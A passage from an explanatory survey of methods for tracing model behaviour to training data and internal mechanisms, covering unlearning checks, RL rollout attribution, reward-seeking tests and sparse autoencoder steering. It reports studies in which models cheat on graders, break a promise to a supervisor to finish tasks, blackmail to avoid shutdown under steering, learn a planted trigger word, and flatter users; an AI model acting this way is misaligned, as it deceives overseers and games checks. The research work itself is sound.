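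The group with the strongest influence on SocialIQA was customer support text about literature, with a z-score of +16.0. The same group scored −7.3 for social science knowledge, −5.8 for science and technology knowledge and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. This result is strange, and the group is tiny, with about 34,000 documents and less than a thousandth of one percent of the sorted tokens. The researchers took equally large samples from most groups, so their map shows how useful a typical document of each kind is, regardless of how many there are. When they weighted the groups by tokens, technical text and tutorials made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA.

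On Matlin and colleagues' project page, the 20 most influential groups for SocialIQA are split evenly between conversational text and long explanatory text that resembles documentation. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes only part of the results when it presents the main finding as unusually heavy reliance on narrative and interpersonal writing.

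### Why averages over groups are steadier

A single document's score is noisy, partly because TrackStar compresses the gradients and partly because any one text has accidental features. Averaging n independent scores divides the random error by √n. Suppose document scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages of two groups differ by 0.05. A researcher who compared one document from each group would learn almost nothing about that difference. With 10,000 documents from each, the error in each average is 0.01 and the error in their difference is about 0.014, so the difference is easy to detect.

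Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the documents in a group share. TrackStar scales every gradient to unit length, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspected that this gives very short texts too much weight. A group of mostly short texts could therefore have a biased average however many documents it contains. Length alone can't explain the customer support result, though, since the same documents scored high for one test and low for the others. An average can also hide a few very important documents among thousands of useless ones, and the classifier that sorts documents into groups sometimes puts them in the wrong one.

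The study took about 37,000 processor-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour, and more than half of that was spent computing the training gradients. But the developer of the flattering model could reuse the stored gradients to see which kinds of text favour an answer with a compliment over the same answer without one.

### The check by unlearning

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model forget the documents they had flagged. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its performance on others. For each of the 24 topics, they had the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a test and, separately, random documents from the same topic. They used three random seeds, which gave 72 comparisons for each test. The measure was

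d = accuracy lost after forgetting influential documents − accuracy lost after forgetting random ones

| Test | Median d, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.3 to +2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed the check for SocialIQA, on which the model originally got 80.3% right. The evidence is weak or absent for the two MMLU tests, and on ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less harm than unlearning random ones. The study's later version adds two models trained on other open datasets. Unlearning was also selective in those models, but the influential groups differed between datasets.

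It is unclear how large the random control sets were. In the paper's first version, they are the same size as the targeted sets, but the research group's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 targeted ones. Forgetting more documents might be expected to do more damage, which would make the SocialIQA result stronger. But a model that trains for a similar time on only 200 documents sees each one more often, which could also do extra damage.

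SocialIQA performance may also be easy to damage. When the researchers made the model forget documents that mattered for ARC-Challenge, the ARC-Challenge score fell by 0.3 points on average and the SocialIQA score by 1.8. Comparing with random documents from the same topic partly corrects for this. A stricter control would be to make the model forget documents that rank highly for another test and check whether the SocialIQA score falls just as much.

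The comparison also tests the ranking of documents within topics more than it tests the map. Confirming that literature matters more than other topics would require comparing the damage between topics, and those results are less clear. When the researchers made the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, forgetting education and jobs did the most damage on average across the four tests. Forgetting random documents from the whole corpus lowered SocialIQA performance about as much as forgetting documents from many of the single topics did. The researchers also compared forgetting influential documents from the highest-scoring topic with forgetting the most influential documents from any topic. Restricting the documents to one topic made the damage less specific to the intended test on all three tests where they could judge this. When they chose the topic after trial runs, the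 result reversed for SocialIQA and for MMLU's science and technology questions.

Even a clear result would not show whether the model needed these documents to learn social reasoning. Unlearning starts from a finished model and pushes it away from certain texts, which can disrupt an ability the model learned from other texts. A model that had never seen the documents might have learned social reasoning from novels, forums or the rest of the web. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show which internal features the documents helped to form. Pretraining small models with and without the literature documents, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with sentences for each grammatical pattern, would test more directly whether social reasoning depends on them.

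## Tracing behaviour learned by reinforcement learning

Pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples exist before training starts, so a developer can remove one and leave the rest as they were. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the rollouts it learns from, so removing one also changes later ones. Without one of its rollouts at step 50, the flattering model would have had slightly different weights at step 51. It would then have written slightly different responses, and by step 500 the runs with and without that rollout might have little text in common.

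A rollout's effect also depends on its score. GRPO, the method in the one-problem experiments, multiplies each response's gradient by an advantage, computed from the rewards r of all the responses to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Without the first response, the other three would have the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

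The reward itself may also cause the behaviour. If a reward model gives compliments higher scores, removing a few thousand flattering rollouts may do little to reduce flattery, because the language model will write more of them and the reward will reinforce those too.

### OpenAI's creature words

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's answers and asked that a check of verbal habits include both words. The check found that since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

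The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue to the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This is only a correlation. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, and the people who chose it may have asked different questions from other users.

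OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained either word with rollouts on the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the rollouts with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. An audit needs at least 21 datasets to give this percentage (16 of 21). If the reward had no preference and each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would favour those rollouts about 1.3% of the time.

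Comparing rollouts on the same task gives better evidence than the usage figures because it rules out differences between tasks. But the rollouts with goblins may also have had more jokes or livelier metaphors. A simple experiment would be to replace the goblins in saved rollouts with something ordinary and score the texts again, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without it. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. This suggests that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it, though something else in the training could have raised both rates.

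A later model can also learn from model-written rollouts if they end up in its supervised fine-tuning data, even without any reward for the Nerdy style. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples could have taught GPT-5.5 the habit, but the search did not measure how much they contributed to it.

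OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. This intervention changed which system prompts the model received, but not how it had been trained. The released GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to avoid mentioning the creatures.

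For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, but it does not report retraining a model with only the reward removed. The reward very likely contributed to the habit, since OpenAI found that it favoured creature words and it was tied to the personality where they were most common. It is still unknown how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused data. Four training runs, one for each combination of with or without the reward and with or without the creature examples, would separate the two causes.

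### How a trait can rise without a reward of its own

A reward for playful answers can make goblins more common even if it gives no credit for goblins. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with a formula that biologists know as the Price equation. Let s be 1 if a response contains a creature word and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

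change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

The new model's average of s weights each response by its old probability times ω, so it equals the old model's average of ω·s. Since ω averages 1 under the old model, subtracting the old model's average of s leaves the covariance of ω and s.

Suppose 2% of responses contain a creature word and an update makes those responses 10% more likely, perhaps because they tend to be funnier. The covariance is 0.02 × 1.1 − 0.02 = 0.002, so the share rises to 2.2%. Twenty such updates would bring it to 13%. A trait that appears in no response has a covariance of zero and cannot grow in this way.

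Soubki and colleagues tested how well samples of responses can estimate the covariance. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. If the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, but if they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. The estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, averaged over three seeds. Following suggestions that were right at least half the time earned more reward than guessing among four options, which succeeds only a quarter of the time, so the trait was probably less incidental than goblins were.

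They also tracked 15 sparse autoencoder latents in a larger Qwen model while it trained on maths word problems. Latents that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active, and the estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. The team updated only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same latent activations. In ordinary training these activations can change too, which adds a second term to the formula.

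The equation holds whatever caused the update, so it measures a change without identifying its cause or predicting the next one. The developer of the flattering model could use it to find the updates where compliments became more likely, then examine the rewards and prompts from those updates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

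### Ranking rollouts when the cause is known

Gradient methods such as TracIn and TRAK can also score rollouts, but most tests of these methods use fixed training data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for reinforcement learning. Nautiyal, an independent researcher working alone, used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples began to teach the model this association, and 1,000 steps of GRPO followed. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts received a reward bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received this bonus. Three models trained with different seeds wrote QZXBT in answer to 20, 8 and 14 of 20 new trigger prompts.

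In an earlier, closely matched experiment where the bonus was available throughout, Nautiyal had tested the cause by retraining without the bonus rollouts. The share of trigger prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random didn't change the share with any seed. A drop of 15 points is only three answers out of 20, but the random controls are strong evidence that the bonus rollouts mattered. With one seed, the model still produced QZXBT about 65% of the time without the bonus rollouts, because the supervised examples also contributed to the behaviour.

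The first test gave every rollout in a training step the same gradient, then ranked the rollouts by how closely that gradient matched the gradient for producing QZXBT. If N rollouts had earned the bonus, the table shows how many of them were among the N top-ranked rollouts.

| Ranking method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
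| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The three targeted methods did well, but ranking by gradient size (fourth row) did best with two of the three seeds, even though it uses no information about QZXBT. GRPO learns only from differences in reward, and the bonus created such differences, so the steps that contained bonus rollouts had large gradients.

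The targeted methods had therefore found the steps in which the model was learning anything. Within those steps, 43% to 47% of the rollouts had earned the bonus, and every method, including random ranking, came within about three percentage points of that share. Because each step had only one gradient, no method could have distinguished the rollouts that earned the bonus from the others in the same step.

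Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs held only short codes (hashes) computed from the text, so this test used new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it for the same prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. Ranking responses by their average log-probability per token, without using gradients, did at least as well as every gradient method. With the third seed, it scored 0.724, compared with 0.669 for the best method based on the gradient's direction.

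This happened because the model had already learned the behaviour. Between 82% and 93% of its responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it tended to have a low probability. Nautiyal calls this a fluency confound. After a correction for fluency, the direction of the gradient scored higher than its size with the second seed (0.62 against 0.52), but lower with the first (0.49 against 0.73) and third (0.63 against 0.74). On a new sample of responses from the second seed's model, with the same weights, the direction score fell to 0.53, which is not clearly better than guessing.

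One result held with all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient from the QZXBT tokens alone and compared it with a target built from QZXBT tokens in real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With a target that put QZXBT at the start of an artificial reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The few tokens that carry the behaviour may therefore hold a signal that gets lost in the gradient of a long response. But both gradients came from the same word, and the model uses the same weights to read and write it, which could explain some of the similarity.

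The tests lead to a checklist that a developer can apply to any ranking of rollouts:

- Rank by gradient size alone. If a targeted method can't beat this, it hasn't been shown to find the behaviour.
- Work out the best possible score before starting. Storing one gradient per step saves space but rules out finding single rollouts.
- Check that the compressed gradients cover the relevant weights. An early version of BehaviorTrace used only the first 65,536 weights, which left out the trigger's tokens altogether.
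- Build the target from real responses. For flattery, this means compliments the model actually wrote, in the context where it wrote them.
- Compare the method with a ranking by log-probability, and correct for fluency.
- Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and several samples of responses from each model.

It also makes sense to save the full text and reward of every rollout, since nobody can trace a response from its hash.

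BehaviorTrace is weak evidence about how well attribution works on large models. It covers one small model, one reinforcement learning method and a behaviour that a text search could find almost perfectly. Nautiyal also tested only one type of estimator on single rollouts. Praise varies in wording and can extend over a whole answer, so a token-level method may not work for it. The results still show that an attribution score can easily look good for the wrong reason, and a study of a larger model would need the same controls.

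### Dropping rollouts during training

Attribution can be useful even when it doesn't identify a cause. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score rollouts before the model learns from them and discard those that seem to push it the wrong way. They use PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. Each rollout's advantage depends on this prediction instead of on the other responses to the same prompt, which makes it easier to treat rollouts separately. The score is

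score = ∇L(rollout) · ∇L(reference solutions)

where the first loss is PPO's and the second is the ordinary next-token loss on a set of solutions that people prefer. A positive score means that learning from the rollout should also make the reference solutions more likely. Shu and colleagues drop rollouts with negative scores and give the others weight in proportion to their scores.

One discarded rollout was about a half-hour newscast with 24 minutes of news, sports and weather. The model calculated the remaining advertising time as "24 − 30 = 6" minutes. A reward that checks only the final answer would accept this rollout, because 6 is correct even though the equation is wrong.

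The method beat its competitors by a statistically significant margin in 36 of 45 comparisons, across five models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tasks in mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. With the method, Qwen2.5-3B answered school maths problems correctly 69.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% after ordinary PPO. The chance that at least one of several answers was right hardly changed, from 85.5% to 86.0%, so most of the gain came from giving correct answers more consistently.

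Randomly discarding half the rollouts worked less well in tests on the smallest model, so the choice of rollouts mattered. But the error bars come from running each trained model five times and don't seem to cover differences between training runs. The method also uses reference solutions, which ordinary PPO doesn't. A fairer comparison would let the PPO model learn from them too.

Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for faulty reasoning in rollouts with correct answers. In mathematics, 23% to 30% of the rollouts with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11% to 19% of those with positive scores. Flawed logic and nonsense were also more common among the negative ones, but GPT-4o found no fault in most of the discarded rollouts with correct answers. The score is a rough filter, so a negative score alone doesn't show that a rollout is misleading.

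Nautiyal's objection about gradient size applies only to how this method weights the rollouts it keeps. The method drops rollouts based on the sign of their score, which the size of a gradient can't change. The developer of the flattering model could try the same approach with plain, accurate answers as the reference solutions, but would need to check that the filter reduced praise and not just the length or warmth of the answers.

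### Testing what a stage of training changed

A developer can also test what reinforcement learning changed in the model as a whole, instead of examining single rollouts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its responses. As long as the grader rewards helpful answers, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its users, so the test has to set what the grader rewards against what helps users.

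The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style f and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when users want f

The contrast is necessary because a model that learns only what its grader likes may infer that users like it too. In early trials with a single authority, models reasoned this way. The researchers also avoided describing how AI models behave, since a model could just copy the descriptions.

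They applied the test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Covering three neutral choices of coding style and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly on average. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the shift was not just a general improvement in learning from documents.

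In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. After reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were reversed. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

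Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with a known tendency. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and that training raised its average grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The method also mostly identified the right authority in three models that were each trained to please a particular authority, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four coding tests.

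This is good evidence that the o3 checkpoints differ in how they respond to what they have learned about their grader. It doesn't show which rewards, tasks or rollouts caused the difference, and it comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's expectations enough. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work, and warn that a negative result on a new model could have either explanation.

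Changing the training tasks gives more direct evidence about causes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model often cheated. On alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but could be made to comply when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Because the model trained on all the bad tasks together, the experiment doesn't show which of them taught it to cheat.

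## What the evidence supports about internal mechanisms

Suppose the developer of the flattering model has found a sparse autoencoder latent that seems to stand for praise. Each of these findings would support a stronger claim about it than the one before:

1. The latent is more active in the new model than in the old one.
2. It is active when the model pays a compliment and mostly inactive otherwise.
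3. Changing the latent changes how often the model pays compliments.
4. Changing the training data changes whether, or how fast, the latent forms.

The first finding comes from model diffing, and the crosscoder artefacts described earlier are a reason to double-check it. The second is only a correlation, because the latent may respond to a compliment the model has already begun to write rather than cause it. The third requires the developer to intervene in the model, and the fourth requires the developer to intervene in its training. Researchers rarely have all four findings for the same latent.

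### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They set the component's activation to zero or, in mean ablation, to its average over many texts. The average is often better because later layers may never normally receive a zero there. If ablating the praise latent cuts flattering openings from 30% to 5%, the model probably relied on that latent. But a damaged model also flatters less, so the developer has to check that the model's other abilities survive. If two components do the same job, ablating either one alone may change nothing, so a lack of change doesn't show that a component is unused. Removing one of 5,000 near-identical training examples may change nothing for the same reason.

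Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The developer could take a question that gets a compliment and a similar one that doesn't, copy the activation at one layer from the first run into the second, and compute

share restored = (f after patching − f in the plain run) / (f in the flattering run − f in the plain run)

where f is the log-probability of a compliment. If f is −1 in the flattering run, −5 in the plain run and −2 after patching, patching has restored 75% of the difference. The copied activation is one the model really produced, but it contains everything the model had worked out about the question at that layer. Patching a whole layer therefore shows where the relevant information is without showing what it is, and the result may not hold for other pairs of questions.

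Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. It typically misleads researchers when the direction causes a behaviour that the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of several features related to desperation made the model blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. This shows that the feature can lead to blackmail. To show that it normally does, researchers would need a model that blackmails without steering, and would have to check whether weakening the feature stops the blackmail.

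The same post shows how little a feature's description reveals about its effects. Two features that both seem to stand for "green" are active when the model answers a question about the colour of grass. Weakening the first changes the answer to "red", but weakening the second doesn't affect it. The second feature represents colour codes used in web pages, and weakening it changes the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

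Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that most activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to. Ten groups are a small sample, but a developer who picks out a feature by reading the texts that most activate it may do little better than guessing.

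### Latents that did cause an answer

A sparse autoencoder can have two million latents, far too many to ablate one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the effect of ablating each one from a single gradient. For latent i at token t of the prompt, the attribution is

−(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the latent's direction, aₜ the activation, ā the average activation over many prompts, and gₜ the gradient of the loss on the model's answer with respect to the activation. A positive value means that mean ablation would make the answer less likely.

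Suppose one latent has a gradient of −2 and is 0.1 above its average, while another has a gradient of −0.5 and is 3 above its average. Their attributions are 0.2 and 1.5. Strengthening the first latent would increase the answer's probability more, but the second contributed more to the answer the model gave. Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI describe this as the difference between latents that could cause an answer and latents that did.

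One method computes attributions for two answers to the same prompt, one that shows a given behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtracts the second attribution from the first. Averaging over many pairs of answers reduces the noise. The method requires only one model, whereas diffing requires two.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's first test model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The second sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, which is close to the problem with the flattering model. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second, and steered each with the 100 highest-ranked latents. More of these latents changed the behaviour than of the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. A latent can be much more active after fine-tuning without being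 related to the behaviour, and they expect this to happen more often when the fine-tuning is broad.

The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. In well-behaved models, steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent tested. These increases show that the latent can induce the behaviour. Weakening many of the top latents in the misbehaving models made them behave better, which is stronger evidence about what causes it.

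The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it fails when the gradient changes a lot between the latent's actual value and its average. It also covers only the prompt, so it would miss a latent that becomes active after the answer has started. It doesn't use training data, so it can't show which examples led the model to rely on a latent.

### Tracing a component to its training data

The fourth kind of finding comes from *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), whose main example is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the model reads "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely.

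Their score is an influence function with two changes:

influence of z on the head = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z), using the head's own weights only

The target quantity f now measures how well the head performs its function, instead of the probability of an answer. To compute it, Chen and colleagues repeat a block of random tokens and add up how strongly the head's output promotes each correct next token. Because the tokens are random, memorised common phrases can't produce a high score. The gradients and the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian cover only that head's weights.

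The researchers tested the scores on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For each model, they scored all the training data from the period in which induction heads form, then reran that part of training with the same settings and data order. In some runs they ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. Ignoring the samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and adding copies made them form faster. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

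Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Someone cleaning a training corpus would probably throw some of them away. Samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others.

These samples affect how fast the heads develop, but Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the samples are necessary. The heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without them, and continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the data in that period. High-scoring samples from earlier or later in training also worked better than random ones when moved into that period. The ability to form the heads therefore comes from patterns found throughout the corpus.

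The experiments also bear on a long-standing hypothesis that induction heads help models learn from context. Models became better at using earlier text to predict later text when the heads formed faster, and worse when they formed more slowly. But repetitive data could also have trained other parts of the model to use context, and Chen and colleagues accept that such confounders are possible. Ablating the heads in the retrained models would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

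To find out which property of the samples mattered, the researchers had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the smallest model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. This is good evidence that the structure of the samples matters more than their subject.

Chen and colleagues also scored data for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain them. The score ignores indirect effects. Induction heads can depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, and data that helps an induction head only by improving those earlier heads would get no credit. A more basic problem for a developer who wants to use the method on flattery is that nobody has a comparable formula for it, whereas researchers know what an induction head does and can write one.

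### A simplified model of refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to do without a known component. They study refusal in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and first build a simple model that predicts it. They selected 75 sparse autoencoder latents that differ in activity between harmful and harmless prompts. With X for the latents' activations on several thousand prompts and Y for the log-probability that the model answers "I can't", they fit the coefficients

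W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

This is ridge regression, a linear regression in which λ discourages large coefficients. They then take one training step on a single example, measure the changes in X and Y, and calculate the change in W. A coefficient can change because the model represents the prompts differently or because it refuses them more or less often, and the method separates these two effects.

One latent responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Its negative coefficient predicts compliance, and the model indeed refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated the latent most. Training on refusals of harmful requests and training on helpful answers to harmless ones changed the latent's activation by about the same amount. Training on the refusals changed its coefficient more because it had a larger effect on the probability of refusing.

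Training examples often affected more than their own subject. Training the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog had its most unusual effect on a latent for violent scenes, as expected. It also pushed a latent for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright requests towards compliance.

All these findings are about the regression, which is a poor stand-in for the model. It predicted refusals correctly in 64% to 70% of cases, compared with 50% to 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. In most of the experiments, the largest positive coefficient belonged to a latent for ordinary requests for information, even though that latent is associated with fewer refusals in the raw data. Habibi and colleagues think this coefficient offsets the negative ones. A latent's coefficient therefore doesn't show that the latent affects whether the model refuses.

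They also fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, then again without the examples whose main effect fell on unsuitable latents. A judge assessed the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Fine-tuning data | Correct decisions | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Without examples flagged automatically | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
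| Without examples flagged and then reviewed by people | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The reviewed selection gained 4.5 points over the full set, or nine answers out of 200, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The automatic selection gained one answer. Each result comes from one seed, and there was no comparison with removing examples at random, so the gain could come from training on less data or on a different mix of harmful and harmless requests.

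### Does fine-tuning build anything new?

If fine-tuning only makes an existing mechanism more active, removing the responsible examples will leave the mechanism in place, and later training may reactivate it. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2024) examined how fine-tuning affects small models trained on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a symbol occurs in a string. The researchers knew which abilities the models had before fine-tuning, so they could check whether those abilities changed. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that hid an old ability, and a little further training on a suitable task brought the ability back.

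There is similar evidence from larger models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) examined how a Llama model with 7 billion weights tracks which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on other data, including arithmetic, tracked the objects better but mainly used the same components. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice made latents for misaligned personas more active and latents for helpful assistants less active, and steering experiments linked both groups to the misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples can also undo emergent misalignment, which resembles the quick recovery in Jain and colleagues' small models.

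The evidence from GPT-4o is limited because OpenAI trained the sparse autoencoder on the model from before fine-tuning. The autoencoder describes every activation using the original model's concepts, so it can show that existing latents became more active, but it has no latents for new concepts. Finding those requires an autoencoder that is also trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

Minder and colleagues used a dictionary of this kind, their improved crosscoder, and found latents specific to the chat model that passed the test for artefacts. A Qwen model's large gain from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar logic puzzles is also hard to explain as the model using a complete skill it already had more often. Neither result settles the question, because the chat model could have formed its latents by combining old ones, and a higher score doesn't show what changed inside the model.

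Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. A wrapper is new computation, and a new connection between two old latents could produce behaviour that neither could produce alone. The results so far suggest that short, narrow fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms, while long training on unfamiliar tasks may add more new ones. For the flattering model, the developer could ablate the praise latent before and after fine-tuning and compare the effects. If the latent already drives the old model's rare compliments, fine-tuning did not create it.

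### Why one explanation is rarely the only one

Several explanations of a model's internal mechanisms can fit the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite work in which structurally different circuits (sets of connected components) carry out the same abstract mechanism. Two research groups could therefore each find a circuit for flattery that passes their own ablation tests, yet disagree about which components matter.

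Training a sparse autoencoder with a different size, sparsity penalty or random seed can also give different features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and many features were less specific than their labels. For instance, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

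In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can avoid this problem by studying a network's own neurons. He thinks most neurons in large modern models have one main function, and that the field was wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important result but objects to the headline comparison, a rise from 1.7% to 90% in the share of neurons that people can interpret, because the two figures are not directly comparable. Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with a clear meaning needs the same causal tests as a latent.

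Knowing which data caused a behaviour doesn't identify its mechanism either. If retraining without 5,000 examples stops the flattery, those examples may have strengthened a latent for praise or weakened one for criticism. The retraining result would be the same in both cases. Conversely, OpenAI's provocative latent ranked first for two different kinds of misbehaviour, so finding it active in a model would not show what the model was trained on. When filtering fails to remove a broad habit, as in Rosser and Lee's experiments, the model may still have an ordinary mechanism for it.

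### Anthropic's change of priorities

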